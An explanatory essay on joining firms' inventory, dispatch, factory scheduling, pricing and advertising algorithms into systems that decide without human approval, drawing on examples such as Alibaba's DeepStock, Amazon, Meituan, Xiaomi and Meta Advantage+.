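# Joining a firm's logistics, manufacturing, pricing and marketing algorithms into one system that decides without people

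## What does it mean to take people out of a firm's decision loop?

A firm that makes and sells things repeatedly faces the same few decisions, such as how much stock to order, what price to show and which advertisement to buy. Software now makes many of them. Each program mostly works alone, while people set its targets, check its output and resolve its conflicts with the others. A firm could instead join the programs into one system and have its staff stop making or approving everyday decisions altogether.

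Suppose a small firm makes marmalade and sells it in one shop. Every week somebody must decide how many jars to make, how many to ship to the shop, what to charge and how much to spend on advertising. In a large company, these decisions belong to separate business functions: manufacturing, logistics, pricing and marketing.

A jar costs £2 to make, and past sales suggest that the shop sells 500 jars a week, minus 100 for every pound on the price. A program that tries every price and keeps the one with the highest weekly profit will choose £3.50, at which the shop sells 150 jars and makes a profit of £225. Such a program is an *optimiser*: it chooses the action that scores best on a stated *objective*, the quantity that its owners want raised or lowered. If the objective is revenue instead, the program chooses £2.50, and the shop sells 250 jars but makes a profit of only £125. A stock of only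 120 jars would be a *constraint*, a limit within which the program has to choose, and would raise the most profitable price to £3.80. People can also add limits of their own, such as a cap on advertising spending. A fixed limit of this sort on an automated system is called a *guardrail*.

The program has to estimate how buyers will respond to a price, which is harder than the arithmetic. The estimate can be wrong, so the program checks the new sales figures and chooses a price again. This cycle of observing, deciding, acting and observing the result is the *decision loop*.

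Taking people out of the loop concerns *operational decisions*, the frequently repeated ones like those above. It does not concern medium-term planning, such as a sugar contract for the season, or strategy, such as whether to open a second shop or to make marmalade at all. *Will bots take over the supply chain?* (2021) sorts the automation of supply chains similarly, from data entry, through production schedules and stock levels, to assembling a whole supply chain when needed, which researchers had explored least. It sorts by the time span and complexity of the decision, not by the sophistication of the software. A program that negotiates a single purchase may be as sophisticated as one that configures the chain.

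The line blurs when small decisions add up. Choosing which supplier gets this week's sugar order is an operational decision, but a program that moves a little more of the order to the cheaper supplier each week may leave the firm with only one supplier after a year, without anyone having chosen that. *The Rise of Supply Chains That Adapt*, from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, reports that Jeannette Song, who studies operations at Duke, expects future systems to shift orders between suppliers continuously.

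### In, on and out of the loop

A person is *in the loop* when no decision takes effect until that person approves it. A person is *on the loop* when decisions take effect without approval but the person watches and can step in. People are *out of the loop* when nobody approves or watches the decisions. An *override* is a person's change to an algorithm's decision. The labels describe a type of decision rather than a whole firm. The marmalade maker, for example, might approve every price but never look at an advertising bid.

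The definitions are hard to apply to actual managers. A manager who receives forty suggested orders each Monday and approves them all unread is formally in the loop. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a system's *authority*, which decisions it may make, from its *autonomy*, how independently it makes them in practice. The manager's ordering program has no authority to place an order but, in effect, has almost complete autonomy. Her approval still matters because it gives the firm a person to hold responsible and she could start reading the orders at any time, but until she does, the orders are the same as if they were approved automatically.

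This is hard to detect from outside. A careful manager who reads all forty orders and agrees with them leaves the same record, all approvals and no overrides, as one who approves them unread. The autonomy score that Trumpler and colleagues propose would probably not distinguish them either, because it is based on logged interactions between people and software, and an unread approval is logged like any other. A firm could check by adding an absurd order to the list and seeing whether the manager rejects it.

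When a program refers only exceptional orders to a buyer, she is in the loop for those orders but out of it for the rest, unless she also monitors routine orders as they go through. Who decides what counts as an exception matters a great deal, because if the program decides, an order that is badly wrong but looks ordinary never reaches her.

An owner who sets the objective each January and reads the accounts each December is out of the loop for operational decisions, however firmly she controls the firm. According to Trumpler and colleagues, people own the goal at every level of autonomy, including the highest, so owning the goal cannot determine whether someone is in the loop. She is back in the loop if she revises her instructions often enough. For example, an owner who changes the minimum price after studying each week's sales is indirectly setting prices.

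The number of employees doesn't show whether people make a firm's decisions, either. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Organizations Will Produce in an Autonomous Future*, written in the late 2010s, described BottleKeeper, a maker of steel containers with no employees, and Moby Mart, a staffless shop on wheels in Shanghai. Outside companies did the remaining manual work, and somebody still had to monitor the mobile shops, arrange resupply and judge how demand was changing. Conversely, a warehouse can be full of packers who follow a program's instructions, none of whom decides what to stock.

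### A published scale

*Towards Autonomous Supply Chains* (Xu, Mak and colleagues, 2024) describes seven levels of autonomy for supply chains, modelled on the scale used for self-driving cars.

| Level | What runs by itself | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no automation | Nothing, though tools may help | Everything |
| 1: function automation | Single functions, unconnected | Link the functions and keep overall control |
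| 2: process automation | Series of functions in a preset order | Supervise and stand by to step in |
| 3: holistic automation | All major processes, connected | Make the decisions |
| 4: limited autonomy | Decisions within particular functions | Supervise, and decide everything else |
| 5: conditional autonomy | All functions, in specified conditions | Answer calls for help, with their minds elsewhere for long periods |
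| 6: full autonomy | All functions, even in unforeseen situations | Strategy, at most |

The important step is from level 3 to level 4. At level 3, software carries out nearly everything, but people decide what it does. At level 4, the software begins to make decisions, though only within certain functions. For example, it may order extra stock before a predicted surge in demand but still need a person to pick the supplier.

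Xu and colleagues concede that a real supply chain may not fit any one level exactly. Trumpler and colleagues criticise scales of this type more strongly, arguing that they offer only coarse classes, depend on the assessor's judgement and cannot follow a system as it changes. They also give a reason not to assume that a higher level is better. They simulated the beer distribution game, a standard exercise in which the companies along a supply chain order from one another, and found only a weak link between autonomy and cost. More autonomy helped the companies far from the final customer and harmed those close to it. The result comes from one simulated game, but it fits their claim that autonomy and capability are separate dimensions.

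### Automating, merging and removing

The ladder has another drawback: it puts on one line three changes that a firm can make more or less separately.

Automating a function means that software takes over the work of one area. For example, a program that suggests a marmalade price each Monday automates pricing. It isn't connected to any other system, and the shopkeeper stays in the decision loop because they can accept or change the price.

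Merging functions means making their decisions serve one objective for the firm. An owner who sets production, shipping, price and advertising herself, with the whole firm's profit in mind, has fully merged the four functions without software. Level 3 on the scale is roughly what a large company reaches when it connects its processes with software and leaves the decisions to managers.

Removing people means that nobody approves or watches the decisions. Some automation has to make them instead, but it can be as simple as a rule to order 100 jars when stock falls below 40. Supply chains have run on such if-then rules for decades, as Duke University's Fuqua School of Business notes. The rule doesn't optimise anything or factor in price or advertising, but it can run for years without anyone approving an order. A firm can also remove people from decisions made by much more capable software,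 as Amazon did when it moved routine retail decisions from its managers to algorithms.

A *merged system* consists of optimisers for several functions, joined so that they pursue one objective for the firm. It may be one large program, or several programs linked by an *internal price*. This is a charge that one part of the firm sets on a shared resource, such as space in a van, so that the other parts take its cost into account. A merged system could still wait for a manager's approval at every step. A firm that decides without people has adopted the optimisers, joined them, and removed the need for approval.

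A small demonstration by Xu and colleagues removes people from some decisions but not all. They built a simulated meat wholesaler in which software agents choose suppliers, negotiate delivery, send invoices and track the van without human approval. A person still fills in the order form and starts the process, so a human decides how much to order. Although the system is well integrated and runs largely unattended, it isn't clever, because the agents choose by simple preset rules.

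### Forrester, Beer and Simon

The idea is about as old as the business computer. Jay Forrester, an engineer who had built gun controls and one of the first high-speed computers, became a professor of management in 1956. Announcing his book *Industrial Dynamics*, MIT (1961) explained his view of management with the example of a thermostat, which turns the furnace on when the house gets cold and off when it warms up. Forrester saw the same kind of feedback loop in a firm's flows of money, orders, materials and staff, and he thought that studying these loops could integrate marketing, production and the other functions.

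One company in the book had extreme swings in employment, stock and unfilled orders despite fairly steady demand. Forrester's computer study traced the swings mainly to interactions among the company's own policies, and redesigned policies cut the fluctuations in employment and production to about a third. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Jay Forrester's Shock to the System* describes similar work on a factory, in which he translated the manufacturer's policies into algorithms and showed that they could make production unstable even when consumers bought at a constant rate. Having people in the loop does not necessarily keep a firm steady, since the swings occurred while managers were following policies regular enough for a computer to reproduce. Forrester proposed joining the functions and keeping the managers, and wrote that "management science does not mean automatic management."

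In the 1950s people talked of an "automatic factory" controlled by computers. Stafford Beer, who worked for the British company United Steel, compared it to a dog with its spinal cord cut below the brain. The dog's reflexes work, but it cannot learn or adapt. Pickering (2006), in *The Science of the Unknowable*, describes the brain that Beer proposed to add. A T-machine would collect data on the factory and its surroundings and put them into meaningful form. A V-machine would issue commands for buying, production and selling. Between them, a U-machine would keep the inside of the firm in balance with the conditions outside, and reorganise itself whenever the balance failed.

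By 1960 Beer had a simulation of this at the Templeborough Rolling Mills. Each day's figures went into twelve variables, six for the state of the mill and six for its economic environment. Clerks processed the figures by hand, and the mill's human managers served as the U-machine. This was, in effect, a merged design with people still at its centre, and Beer never found a replacement for the managers. He believed, following his friend Ross Ashby, that a controller needs at least as many possible states as the environment it has to cope with, and he doubted that anyone could design one from parts. So he looked for one in nature, and at one point tried to use a tank of pond life. According to Pickering, the work failed because Beer could not get useful signals in and out of any living system that was complex enough.

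Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of artificial intelligence, addressed this question in a 1960 essay titled "The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?" According to *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois, 2002), Simon predicted that within "much less than twenty-five years" machines would be technically able to replace people in every function of an organisation. To predict whether firms would use them that way, he relied on comparative advantage, the principle that work should go to whoever is *relatively* better at it. If computers were a hundred times faster than executives at investment decisions but only ten times faster at handling employees' grievances, the computers would make the investments and the executives would hear the grievances. A RAND Corporation paper, *What have computers to do with management?* (1959), had made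 much the same point, arguing that as programming problems diminished, the choice between person and machine would depend less on feasibility and more on economics. Simon asked about a single corporation, but the essayist Scott Alexander and the AI researcher Andrew Critch have since imagined whole economies of firms managed by machines.

Simon expected computers to match the brain's problem-solving within about a decade, but they had not done so by the end of the 1970s. Langlois judged in 2002 that Simon's predictions about work had held up remarkably well. Simon thought that eyes, hands and legs would be harder to replace than calculation, and that people would gradually move from assembly work and routine maintenance into design, management and personal service ("perhaps more of us will be salesmen").

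It is less clear how long this will hold. Comparative advantage protects the executive's job only while machine time is scarce, when an hour of computing spent on grievances is an hour taken from something more valuable. Machine time was very scarce in 1960. Langlois also argued that it is usually cheaper to give a narrow machine orderly surroundings than to build a flexible one, so firms would still need people as buffers between orderly production and a disorderly world. He was writing two decades before *AI agents*, programs that use language models and software tools to take actions over many steps. Trumpler and colleagues describe these agents as increasingly able to interpret unstructured information, break a broad goal into tasks and adjust when conditions change, which is much of the work Langlois expected people to keep doing.

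## Which logistics and manufacturing decisions do algorithms already make?

Firms have probably automated stock ordering further than any other operational decision. The marmalade shop, for example, sells about 150 jars a week at £3.50. Suppose a program orders jars every Monday and each delivery takes two weeks. Today's order has to last until next Monday's order arrives, three weeks from now, so the program plans for three weeks of sales.

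It forecasts sales of 450 jars and adds 60 in case they run high, which gives a target of 510. It then counts 250 jars in the shop and 140 on the way, 390 in all, and orders the missing 120. As a formula:

order = max(target − stock on hand − stock on the way, 0)

This rule is a *base-stock policy*. If the shop already had 530 jars in stock or on the way, the program would order nothing. Counting only the jars in stock would be an expensive mistake, because the program would order 260 today and order the same missing jars again next week.

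The 60 spare jars come from weighing two costs. A missed sale loses the shop £1.50, the price minus the cost of making a jar. Suppose that keeping an unsold jar until the next order costs 10p. The standard calculation divides the cost of a missed sale by the sum of the two costs, £1.50 / £1.60, or about 94%. The target should therefore cover sales 94% of the time. If three-week sales follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 40 jars, the target is about 510 jars. An owner who hates empty shelves can set a higher cost for a missed sale, and every later order will change automatically.

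Usually, one system forecasts demand as accurately as possible and another turns the forecast into an order, an arrangement that Maggiar, Eisenach and colleagues (2025) call "predict, then optimize" in *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management*. In their test on realistic demand data, a single program trained to choose the order directly did better. Alibaba and Amazon have both tried this approach on real stock.

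### DeepStock at Alibaba

Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, uses a method derived from the base-stock rule on its shopping platform Tmall. *DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network that Alibaba trains by *reinforcement learning*. The network learns by trial and reward in a simulation that replays 90 days of past sales for tens of thousands of products.

For each product in each warehouse, the network takes in the current stock, the deliveries on the way and 190 other numbers. Some of these never or rarely change, such as the supplier, the delivery time and the profit margin. Others change from day to day, such as upcoming promotions, the season and trends on social media.

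A network of this kind would normally output an order quantity. Xie and colleagues instead use two techniques, which they call *policy regularisations*, to build some common sense about inventory into how the program interprets the network's output.

The base-stock regularisation makes the output a target stock level. The program subtracts the stock on hand and on the way from that target and orders the difference. This discourages big orders for a warehouse that is already full.

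The coefficient regularisation makes the network output five multipliers. The program multiplies short-term past sales, long-term past sales, a short-term forecast, a long-term forecast and a constant by these numbers, and adds up the results. For the marmalade shop, the first four figures might be 150, 140, 160 and 150 jars a week, and the constant 1. Multipliers of 0.5, 0.5, 1.5, 0.8 and 5 would give 75 + 70 + 240 + 120 + 5 = 510 jars. Because the multipliers act on a product's own sales figures, one network can handle both a product that sells 10 units a week and one that sells 10,000.

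DeepStock uses both devices, so the five multipliers produce a target and the program orders whatever is needed to reach it. The devices make sensible orders easier to learn, which matters when a single training run takes about 24 hours. They don't rule out any order, because the network could in principle learn to cancel them out. In a test on 5,000 products, using the same training method without the devices raised the share of days out of stock by 10 percentage points and the time stock was held by about six days.

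The reward has to balance running out of stock against holding too much. The textbook method assigns a cost to each missed sale, but Alibaba cannot see how many customers leave because a product is sold out. It therefore tracks the *stock-out rate*, the share of days that end with nothing left, and the *turnover time*, the average stock at the end of the day divided by average daily sales. A shop that closes with 60 jars and sells 20 a day has a turnover time of three days. Bigger orders generally lower the stock-out rate and lengthen the turnover time. In the test on 5,000 products, Alibaba treated a rise of one percentage point in the stock-out rate as about as bad as two extra days of turnover time. People chose that ratio based on what they judged the business wants, and the program applies it to every order.

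Xie and colleagues report these effects from real use:

| Period | Products under DeepStock | Comparison | Stock-out rate | Turnover time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 10% of imported products | The other 90% | 0.83% lower | 9.53 days shorter |
| April 2025 | All imported products | Simulation of the old programs | No clear difference | 1 day shorter |
| April 2025 | 87% of domestic products | Simulation of the old programs | No clear difference | 2 days shorter |
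| July–August 2025 | Imported products | The same months of 2024 | Not noticeably worse | 20% shorter |

Alibaba picked products with serious stock problems for the July 2024 pilot, which had the most impressive-looking result, and some of those products would probably have improved anyway. The summer 2025 comparison doesn't control for other changes over the year. The April 2025 figures are the best guide to the typical effect, although the old programs' results are simulated. The gain was largest for the fastest-selling domestic products, at about four days, and smallest for the slowest, at less than one.

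Alibaba estimates that the April improvement would cut an average inventory worth 5 billion yuan by 350 million, or 7%. That would save about 13.3 million yuan a year in capital costs. DeepStock was replacing other algorithms, some of which already used reinforcement learning, so these results don't show how it compares with human buyers.

Since October 2025, DeepStock has managed replenishment for all the products that Alibaba itself owns and sells on Tmall. It covers more than 100,000 products in about 20 main warehouses, or over a million combinations of product and warehouse. An earlier version needed a separate model for each group of similar products and a dedicated team of scientists to maintain the models, so much of the range had stayed on simpler methods.

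Full coverage means that the program calculates an order for every product, but people may still approve the orders. Xie and colleagues do not say whether anyone reads the orders before they go to suppliers, or who may override them. People do set the goals for service and turnover, and Alibaba aims to retrain the network about every six weeks. Retraining seems a sensible time for a person to check the network closely because, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) points out, reinforcement learning can settle on a poor policy without any warning sign.

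### Amazon's simulator

In *Deep Inventory Management*, Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues (2022) assumed that Amazon's orders for a product do not affect demand for it, its price or the supplier's delivery time. If that holds, a program can simulate different orders by replaying a past year's demand, prices and delivery times and adding up the money the firm would have made.

When a product is sold out, its recorded sales are zero, however many people wanted it. Amazon still knows how many people viewed the product's page, so Madeka and colleagues estimated demand by multiplying those views by the usual share of viewers who buy. If 1,000 people viewed a sold-out product and 2% normally buy, the simulator records a demand of 20 units.

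The simulator is also *differentiable*. Every step is simple arithmetic: deliveries add to stock and sales reduce it, while sales add to cash and purchases reduce it. The training can therefore use calculus to work out how a slight change to any setting in the network would have changed the total profit, and adjust all the settings accordingly. The method Alibaba chose is less direct, because it has to learn to estimate how good each order is in each situation and then use that estimate to improve the network.

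The two companies also disagree about what the network should output. Amazon's network outputs the order quantity, because base-stock policies are known to be suboptimal when delivery times vary and customers who find an item sold out go elsewhere. Madeka and colleagues cite surveys in which only 15% to 23% of shoppers would wait for a sold-out item. Alibaba argues that its network can learn to depart from the base-stock rule when that works better.

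Xie and colleagues compared the two training methods on Alibaba's data. The differentiable simulator did far better without the regularisations, but Alibaba's method did better with them. The best version of the simulator method then held stock for 2.8 fewer days but ran out on 2.2 percentage points more days, which is worse overall given the relative weight Alibaba puts on the two measures. In artificial data, the simulator method tended to fit its training examples too closely when it had few sales histories, but less so when it had more. Alibaba employees co-wrote the paper, and an Amazon team might have tuned the simulator method better.

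In a cleaner experiment at Amazon, Madeka and colleagues randomly divided 10,000 products between the new network and the company's existing ordering system for 26 weeks. The network's products needed about 12% less stock, give or take 6 percentage points, with no detectable loss of revenue. Maggiar and colleagues, also at Amazon, later described the method as successful in experiments, which is a weaker claim than Alibaba's claim of full coverage. Madeka and colleagues do not say whether buyers could change the network's orders, although Amazon has elsewhere taken away much of buyers' discretion over such decisions.

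The simulator leaves out much that a merged system would have to include. It takes the selling price as given, partly because Amazon often matches competitors' prices, so the network can respond to a price but not set one. DeepStock likewise takes upcoming promotions as an input and cannot change them. Both networks also order each product separately, so nothing in the basic design stops their combined orders from overfilling a warehouse. *Neural Coordination and Capacity Control for Inventory Management* (2024) addresses this problem with a program that puts a price on scarce capacity.

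Firms other than the largest platforms also use automatic ordering. INFORMS's *Franz Edelman Academy* lists the shoemaker ECCO, for its automatic replenishment system, among the 2026 finalists for a leading prize in operations research.

### Dispatch and routes

A hot meal order, unlike a stock order, can't wait a few hours for someone to approve it. Meituan, a Chinese delivery platform, handles more than 70 million orders a day, or about 800 a second on average. *GLIDE* (Sheng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meituan's dispatch system matches these orders with couriers.

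Every 30 minutes, a program forecasts how many orders will flow between different parts of a city, such as from a street of restaurants to a nearby office district. It uses the forecast to divide the city's deliveries into groups of similar workload. Every 30 seconds, another program assigns orders to couriers within each group, often giving several orders to one courier. This program has only those 30 seconds to search, and it can try many more combinations in a small group than in a whole city.

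Meituan tested the new system against its existing one in three cities. The share of delivery runs that carried a single order fell from 46% to 14%, and the share with three or more rose from about 16% to 47%. The average run went from roughly 1.7 orders to 2.6. The test compared the systems as a whole, so it does not separate the effect of better forecasts from the effect of dividing the city. Larger bundles save couriers journeys but can mean colder food for the last customer, which these figures don't measure.

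A language model has a small part in the design. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, helped build a table of how 123 events, including holidays, rainstorms and university terms, shift demand in different kinds of area. When the forecasting program runs, it uses this table and does not call the language model. In tests on past data, the table cut the forecasting error by 7% around Labour Day but slightly increased it for Qixi, a festival for couples, probably because it overstated the festival's effect.

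No dispatcher could approve assignments at this pace, and nobody approves the overall plan. Sheng and colleagues do not say whether supervisors can override the dispatch cycle, but couriers can refuse individual orders. *Potential-Based Greedy Matching for Dynamic Delivery Pooling* (2025) analyses Meituan data in which the platform offers an order to a courier, who accepts it before going to pick it up. *Partially Observable Learning for Multi-Platform Dispatch Optimization* (2026) includes the chance of a refusal in its simulation of the platform. When a courier refuses an order, it goes back to the program, which has to find somebody else.

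Routing programs choose the order in which delivery drivers visit their stops. Ten stops allow more than 3.6 million sequences, so a program searches for a short or quick one without trying them all. MIT News reported in 2021 that drivers often depart from the computed sequence. They know which roads are difficult in heavy traffic, where they can park and which stops go well together. The usual optimisers lack that information, so a driver's changes may improve the route.

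Some large logistics systems only recommend decisions. India's public food distribution system, which serves more than 810 million people, uses a program called Anna Chakra to plan its logistics in each state. INFORMS reports estimated savings of 2.5 billion rupees a year and calls the program "decision support", which suggests that officials still choose whether to follow its plans, though INFORMS does not say who approves them. If officials do make the final choice, the program shows that a logistics system can save large sums while people still decide.

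### Scheduling a factory

A factory makes decisions on several time scales. A production plan sets how many jars of each marmalade to make this month. A *production schedule* assigns each batch to a kettle and a time. A controller then keeps the kettle at the right temperature second by second. This control is routinely automatic, but people may still write the schedule and the plan.

Suppose the marmalade maker has one kettle and two batches to cook today: plain orange, which takes four hours, and ginger, which takes two. The kettle needs an hour's cleaning after ginger but none after plain. Cooking the plain batch first finishes both in six hours. Cooking the ginger first takes seven, but if the van for the ginger leaves after three hours, the ginger will be ready in time only if it is cooked first. An optimiser set to finish both batches as early as possible will start with the plain,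 and one set to avoid late deliveries will start with the ginger.

Real schedules cover many machines and hundreds of jobs, with limits on staff, tools and materials. Some factories use simple rules, such as doing the job with the earliest deadline first. Others use optimisers that start with a workable schedule and keep improving it until time runs out. When a machine breaks down, the program can produce a new schedule in which some customers wait longer, but a person must already have entered which customers matter most.

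"Lights-out" or "dark" factories run without people and so need no lighting. News reports about them mostly describe the machines and leave out the production schedule, which a planner may still have written by hand.

### Lights-out factories

For *探访“黑灯工厂”*, a report for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, Wu and Hong (2026) visited a workshop of the machine-tool maker Shenyang Machine Tool at ten in the evening. Driverless carts were taking metal parts to more than ten large machining centres, where robot arms picked them up and clamped them in place. Almost no one was there. The workshop can run around the clock, and the company has converted three workshops this way. A section head told the reporters that one worker used to mind at most two machines, loading and unloading them by hand, and that production efficiency had since risen by 50%. Wu and Hong do not explain how the company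 measured this.

The artificial intelligence that Wu and Hong describe monitors the workshop for open flames and people smoking, and has little to do with choosing what to make. The company also credits smart energy and lighting systems with cutting monthly energy use by about 15%. Wu and Hong do not say who decides which parts to machine or in what order, or who can stop the line.

The same article describes an ore-processing plant run by Guanbaoshan Mining, part of the steel group Ansteel. Robots inspect and clean the plant while two large mills grind the ore, and the equipment follows instructions from the system from raw material to finished product. The plant floor is dark, but staff in a control centre two kilometres away can control the entire process, so people are still at least on the loop.

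Xiaomi's phone factory in Changping, on the edge of Beijing, opened in July 2024. According to New Atlas, Xiaomi's founder, Lei Jun, said that the 11 production lines had automated "100% of the key processes". SlashGear's *How Xiaomi's Dark Factory Robots Can Pump Out A Phone* puts automation across the whole line at 81%, with a few people supervising and maintaining the machines. It also calls Xiaomi's advertised rate of a phone per second an exaggeration. The factory's stated capacity of 10 million phones a year works out at about one every three seconds, running day and night, which matches the rate New Atlas gives. Neither outlet explains how Xiaomi decides how many of each model to build.

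The longest unattended runs are at a much older factory, a lights-out plant where the Japanese company FANUC has used robots to build robots since 2001. According to *Lights-Out Manufacturing* (2021), from the American manufacturing technology trade association AMT, the plant makes about 50 robots in 24 hours and can run unsupervised for up to 30 days. *The last one turns off the lights*, from the organisers of the German industrial fair Hannover Messe, attributes this to highly standardised processes, maintenance before parts fail and a controlled environment. People usually only inspect the equipment. The same article describes a Philips line in the Netherlands where more than 120 robots assemble shavers and a small team makes the final quality checks.

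FANUC could run a plant for a month without people long before the current generation of AI, which fits Langlois's point about giving machines orderly surroundings. A plant can run that long on a plan that people made before they left, and neither account specifies who makes FANUC's plan or how often it changes. AMT considers lights-out processes more realistic than entire lights-out factories for most manufacturers, and when a process runs alone overnight, someone still has to make the next morning's plan.

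## Which pricing and marketing decisions do algorithms already make?

Firms can hand website prices and advertising bids to software more easily than they can leave a factory to run without people, because changing a price or a bid takes no machinery. The marmalade maker's program was given a formula for weekly sales, 500 jars minus 100 for every pound of the price. A real pricing program has to work out such a formula from the firm's sales records.

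*Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) describes a simple version of the method. A firm tries a range of prices, records its sales at each and fits a straight line to the results. It then charges the price that would earn the most if the line were right, adds the new sales to its records and fits the line again. *Conjectural Variations in Competitive Dynamic Pricing* (2026) describes a more cautious cycle. The program uses only the latest batch of sales, so buyers' old habits drop out of the estimate. It also moves only part of the way towards the new best price, so one strange week has less effect.

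### Trying prices that look worse

Suppose the program skipped the trial prices and charged £3.50 every week. Its sales data would show only that about 150 jars sell at that price. That fits the original formula, but it also fits a formula of 290 jars minus 40 for every pound of the price. If the second formula were correct, buyers would care less about the price, and the shop should charge about £4.62, sell 105 jars and make about £276 a week instead of £225. More weeks at £3.50 would not show which formula is correct.

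To learn how price affects sales, a pricing program sometimes has to charge a price that it calculates to be worse than the best one it has found. Researchers call this *exploration*, and call charging the best known price *exploitation*. The method in *Localized exploration in contextual dynamic pricing achieves dimension-free regret* (2024) explores by adding small random amounts to the price. If sales change linearly with price, the program learns most by raising or lowering the price at random, with equal probability, by the full amount its owner allows.

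If the original formula is right, charging 10p too much or too little costs the marmalade maker only £1 a week, while a 50p error costs £25. But the effects of small changes are hard to see because weekly sales vary by about 23 jars for reasons unrelated to price, and a 10p change moves them by only 10. To estimate, to within about 20 jars, how a £1 price rise affects weekly sales, the shop would need roughly 130 weeks of 10p changes or five weeks of 50p changes. Either way, it would give up about £130 in profit. An online shop with thousands of buyers a day could use small changes and still learn quickly.

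The coin toss also prevents the common mistake of attributing a change in sales to price when it has another cause. If an owner raises the price every December, when people are buying presents, the records will show higher sales at higher prices. A program that fits a line to those records may estimate that raising the price of marmalade increases sales. In the model in *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices*, a program with such an estimate always charges the highest price allowed. A price ceiling is therefore a sensible safeguard even for a program that usually works well.

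The program in *Localized exploration in contextual dynamic pricing achieves dimension-free regret* stops experimenting with prices once its estimates are precise enough. The experiments take up so little of its running time that the lost revenue is negligible. But if buyers' tastes change or a competitor opens nearby, the program has to start experimenting again, which is a reason to keep making small random price changes all the time.

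### Following a rival's price

Many repricing programs instead follow a rule such as "charge 5p less than the cheapest rival, but never less than £2.20". These programs don't need to estimate demand or run experiments, and they react as soon as the rival's price changes. Amazon offers its marketplace sellers a free one, in which the seller picks a rule and sets a minimum and a maximum price.

The rule doesn't compare the results of different prices, as an optimiser would. If a rival clears out old jars at £2.25, the rule cuts the shop's price to £2.20 and its profit to 20p a jar, even if most of the shop's customers would never have visited the rival. An optimiser might keep the price where it was. But optimisers that leave competitors' prices out of their estimates can all end up charging more than they would under normal competition.

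### How widely firms use automatic pricing

A European Commission inquiry into online shopping, completed in 2017, found that about half of the retailers surveyed tracked rivals' prices, and two thirds of those used software to do it. More of the retailers using software changed their own prices by hand than automatically. Fully automatic pricing has probably spread since then.

Airlines have used optimisation software to manage fares since the 1980s, while analysts watch the results and adjust them. In July 2025, Delta Air Lines told investors that a newer AI system was setting about 3% of its domestic fares, and that the company aimed to raise this to 20% by the end of the year.

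A pricing program can explore demand by showing customers random prices, but some customers then pay more than others for the same product. Instacart, an American grocery delivery service, ran price experiments for retailers. In 2025 Consumer Reports and its partners asked 437 volunteers to look up the same products on Instacart, from the same shops and at the same time. About three quarters of the products appeared at more than one price, and the highest price was up to 23% above the lowest. After complaints from customers and politicians, Instacart announced in December 2025 that it would end the experiments.

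Ride-hailing software sets each fare in the moments between a passenger's request and the offer on the screen, too quickly for a person to approve it. People choose the general policy and can cap fares in an emergency. Firms rarely publish how often a person approves a price change, but how quickly prices are set is a fair guide. A shop that changes its prices weekly, for example, has time for somebody to check them.

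### Bidding for one viewer

For the same reason, people no longer approve each online advertising purchase. When somebody opens Instagram or searches on Google, the platform auctions the advertising space on the screen in a fraction of a second. Showing one advertisement to one person is called an *impression*, and a popular campaign may buy millions.

Suppose the marmalade maker starts selling boxes of four jars online for £14, at a profit of £6. If 3 in every 1,000 strangers who see the advertisement buy a box, showing it to a stranger is worth 0.3% of £6, or 1.8p. If 20 in every 1,000 past customers buy one, showing it to a past customer is worth 12p. An automated bidder predicts how likely each viewer is to buy and bids accordingly. The highest bid doesn't always win, because the platform also considers how likely the viewer is to respond and how good the advertisement is.

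The platform has to do much of this work while the page loads. On Meta's apps, according to Rijo's *Explaining Advantage+* (2026), a system called Andromeda first narrows tens of millions of possible advertisements to thousands. A second model, GEM, then ranks the remaining ones.

Software also decides how to split the advertising budget between channels. If another £10 would sell two boxes on YouTube but only one through search, the program moves £10 from search to YouTube. It keeps doing this until an extra pound would bring in about the same in both channels. This requires predicting the effect of the next pound, because a channel with a high average return may already have reached everyone who is interested.

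### Performance Max and Advantage+

Google's Performance Max, launched in 2021, combines all of these decisions in one type of campaign. According to Google's help pages, the advertiser supplies a goal, a budget, some text and pictures, and optional hints about likely customers. Google's software assembles the advertisements, bids in each auction and spreads the budget over Search, YouTube, Gmail, Maps and other places where Google sells space. It can also write new text and choose which page of the advertiser's website to link to.

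An advertiser can give Performance Max a target for sales per pound of advertising. If the marmalade maker sets a target of £4, the program can spend an average of £3.50 to sell a £14 box, leaving £2.50 of the £6 profit. With a target below about £2.33, the firm would lose money on average. Google's program can't account for this unless the firm supplies the cost of making the marmalade.

Advantage+ is Meta's equivalent for Facebook, Instagram and its other apps. According to Meta's *Advantage+ Campaign Experience for Sales, App, and Leads*, a campaign has Advantage+ status only if three things are automated together:

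- **Budget.** The advertiser sets one budget for the campaign, and Meta's software divides it up.
- **Audience.** The software may look beyond the people the advertiser had in mind. Most of what the advertiser enters about age, gender and interests becomes a suggestion, though the location remains a firm limit.
- **Placement.** The campaign may run anywhere that Meta sells space.

If the advertiser takes back any one of these, the whole campaign loses the status. The advertiser can still choose among four bidding strategies. Three of them limit the cost of a result, limit each bid, or require a minimum return on spending. Meta recommends the fourth, which has none of these constraints and looks for the cheapest results the budget can buy.

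Meta has been removing advertisers' manual controls. Rijo reports that in January 2025 the company removed the option to exclude people with particular interests, saying that campaigns did 22% better without such exclusions. Hutchinson reported in *Meta removes option to exclude ad placements* in August 2026 that brands will no longer be able to choose which of Meta's apps carry their advertisements. An advertiser who wants to supervise the algorithms has fewer ways to step in than a year or two ago.

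### How far Meta has got with automating whole campaigns

In 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta aimed to fully automate advertising on its platforms by the end of 2026. According to Social Media Today's summary of the plan, a business would supply a product picture and a budget, or perhaps only its web address. AI would then make the whole advertisement, including video and text, decide who should see it and suggest how much to spend.

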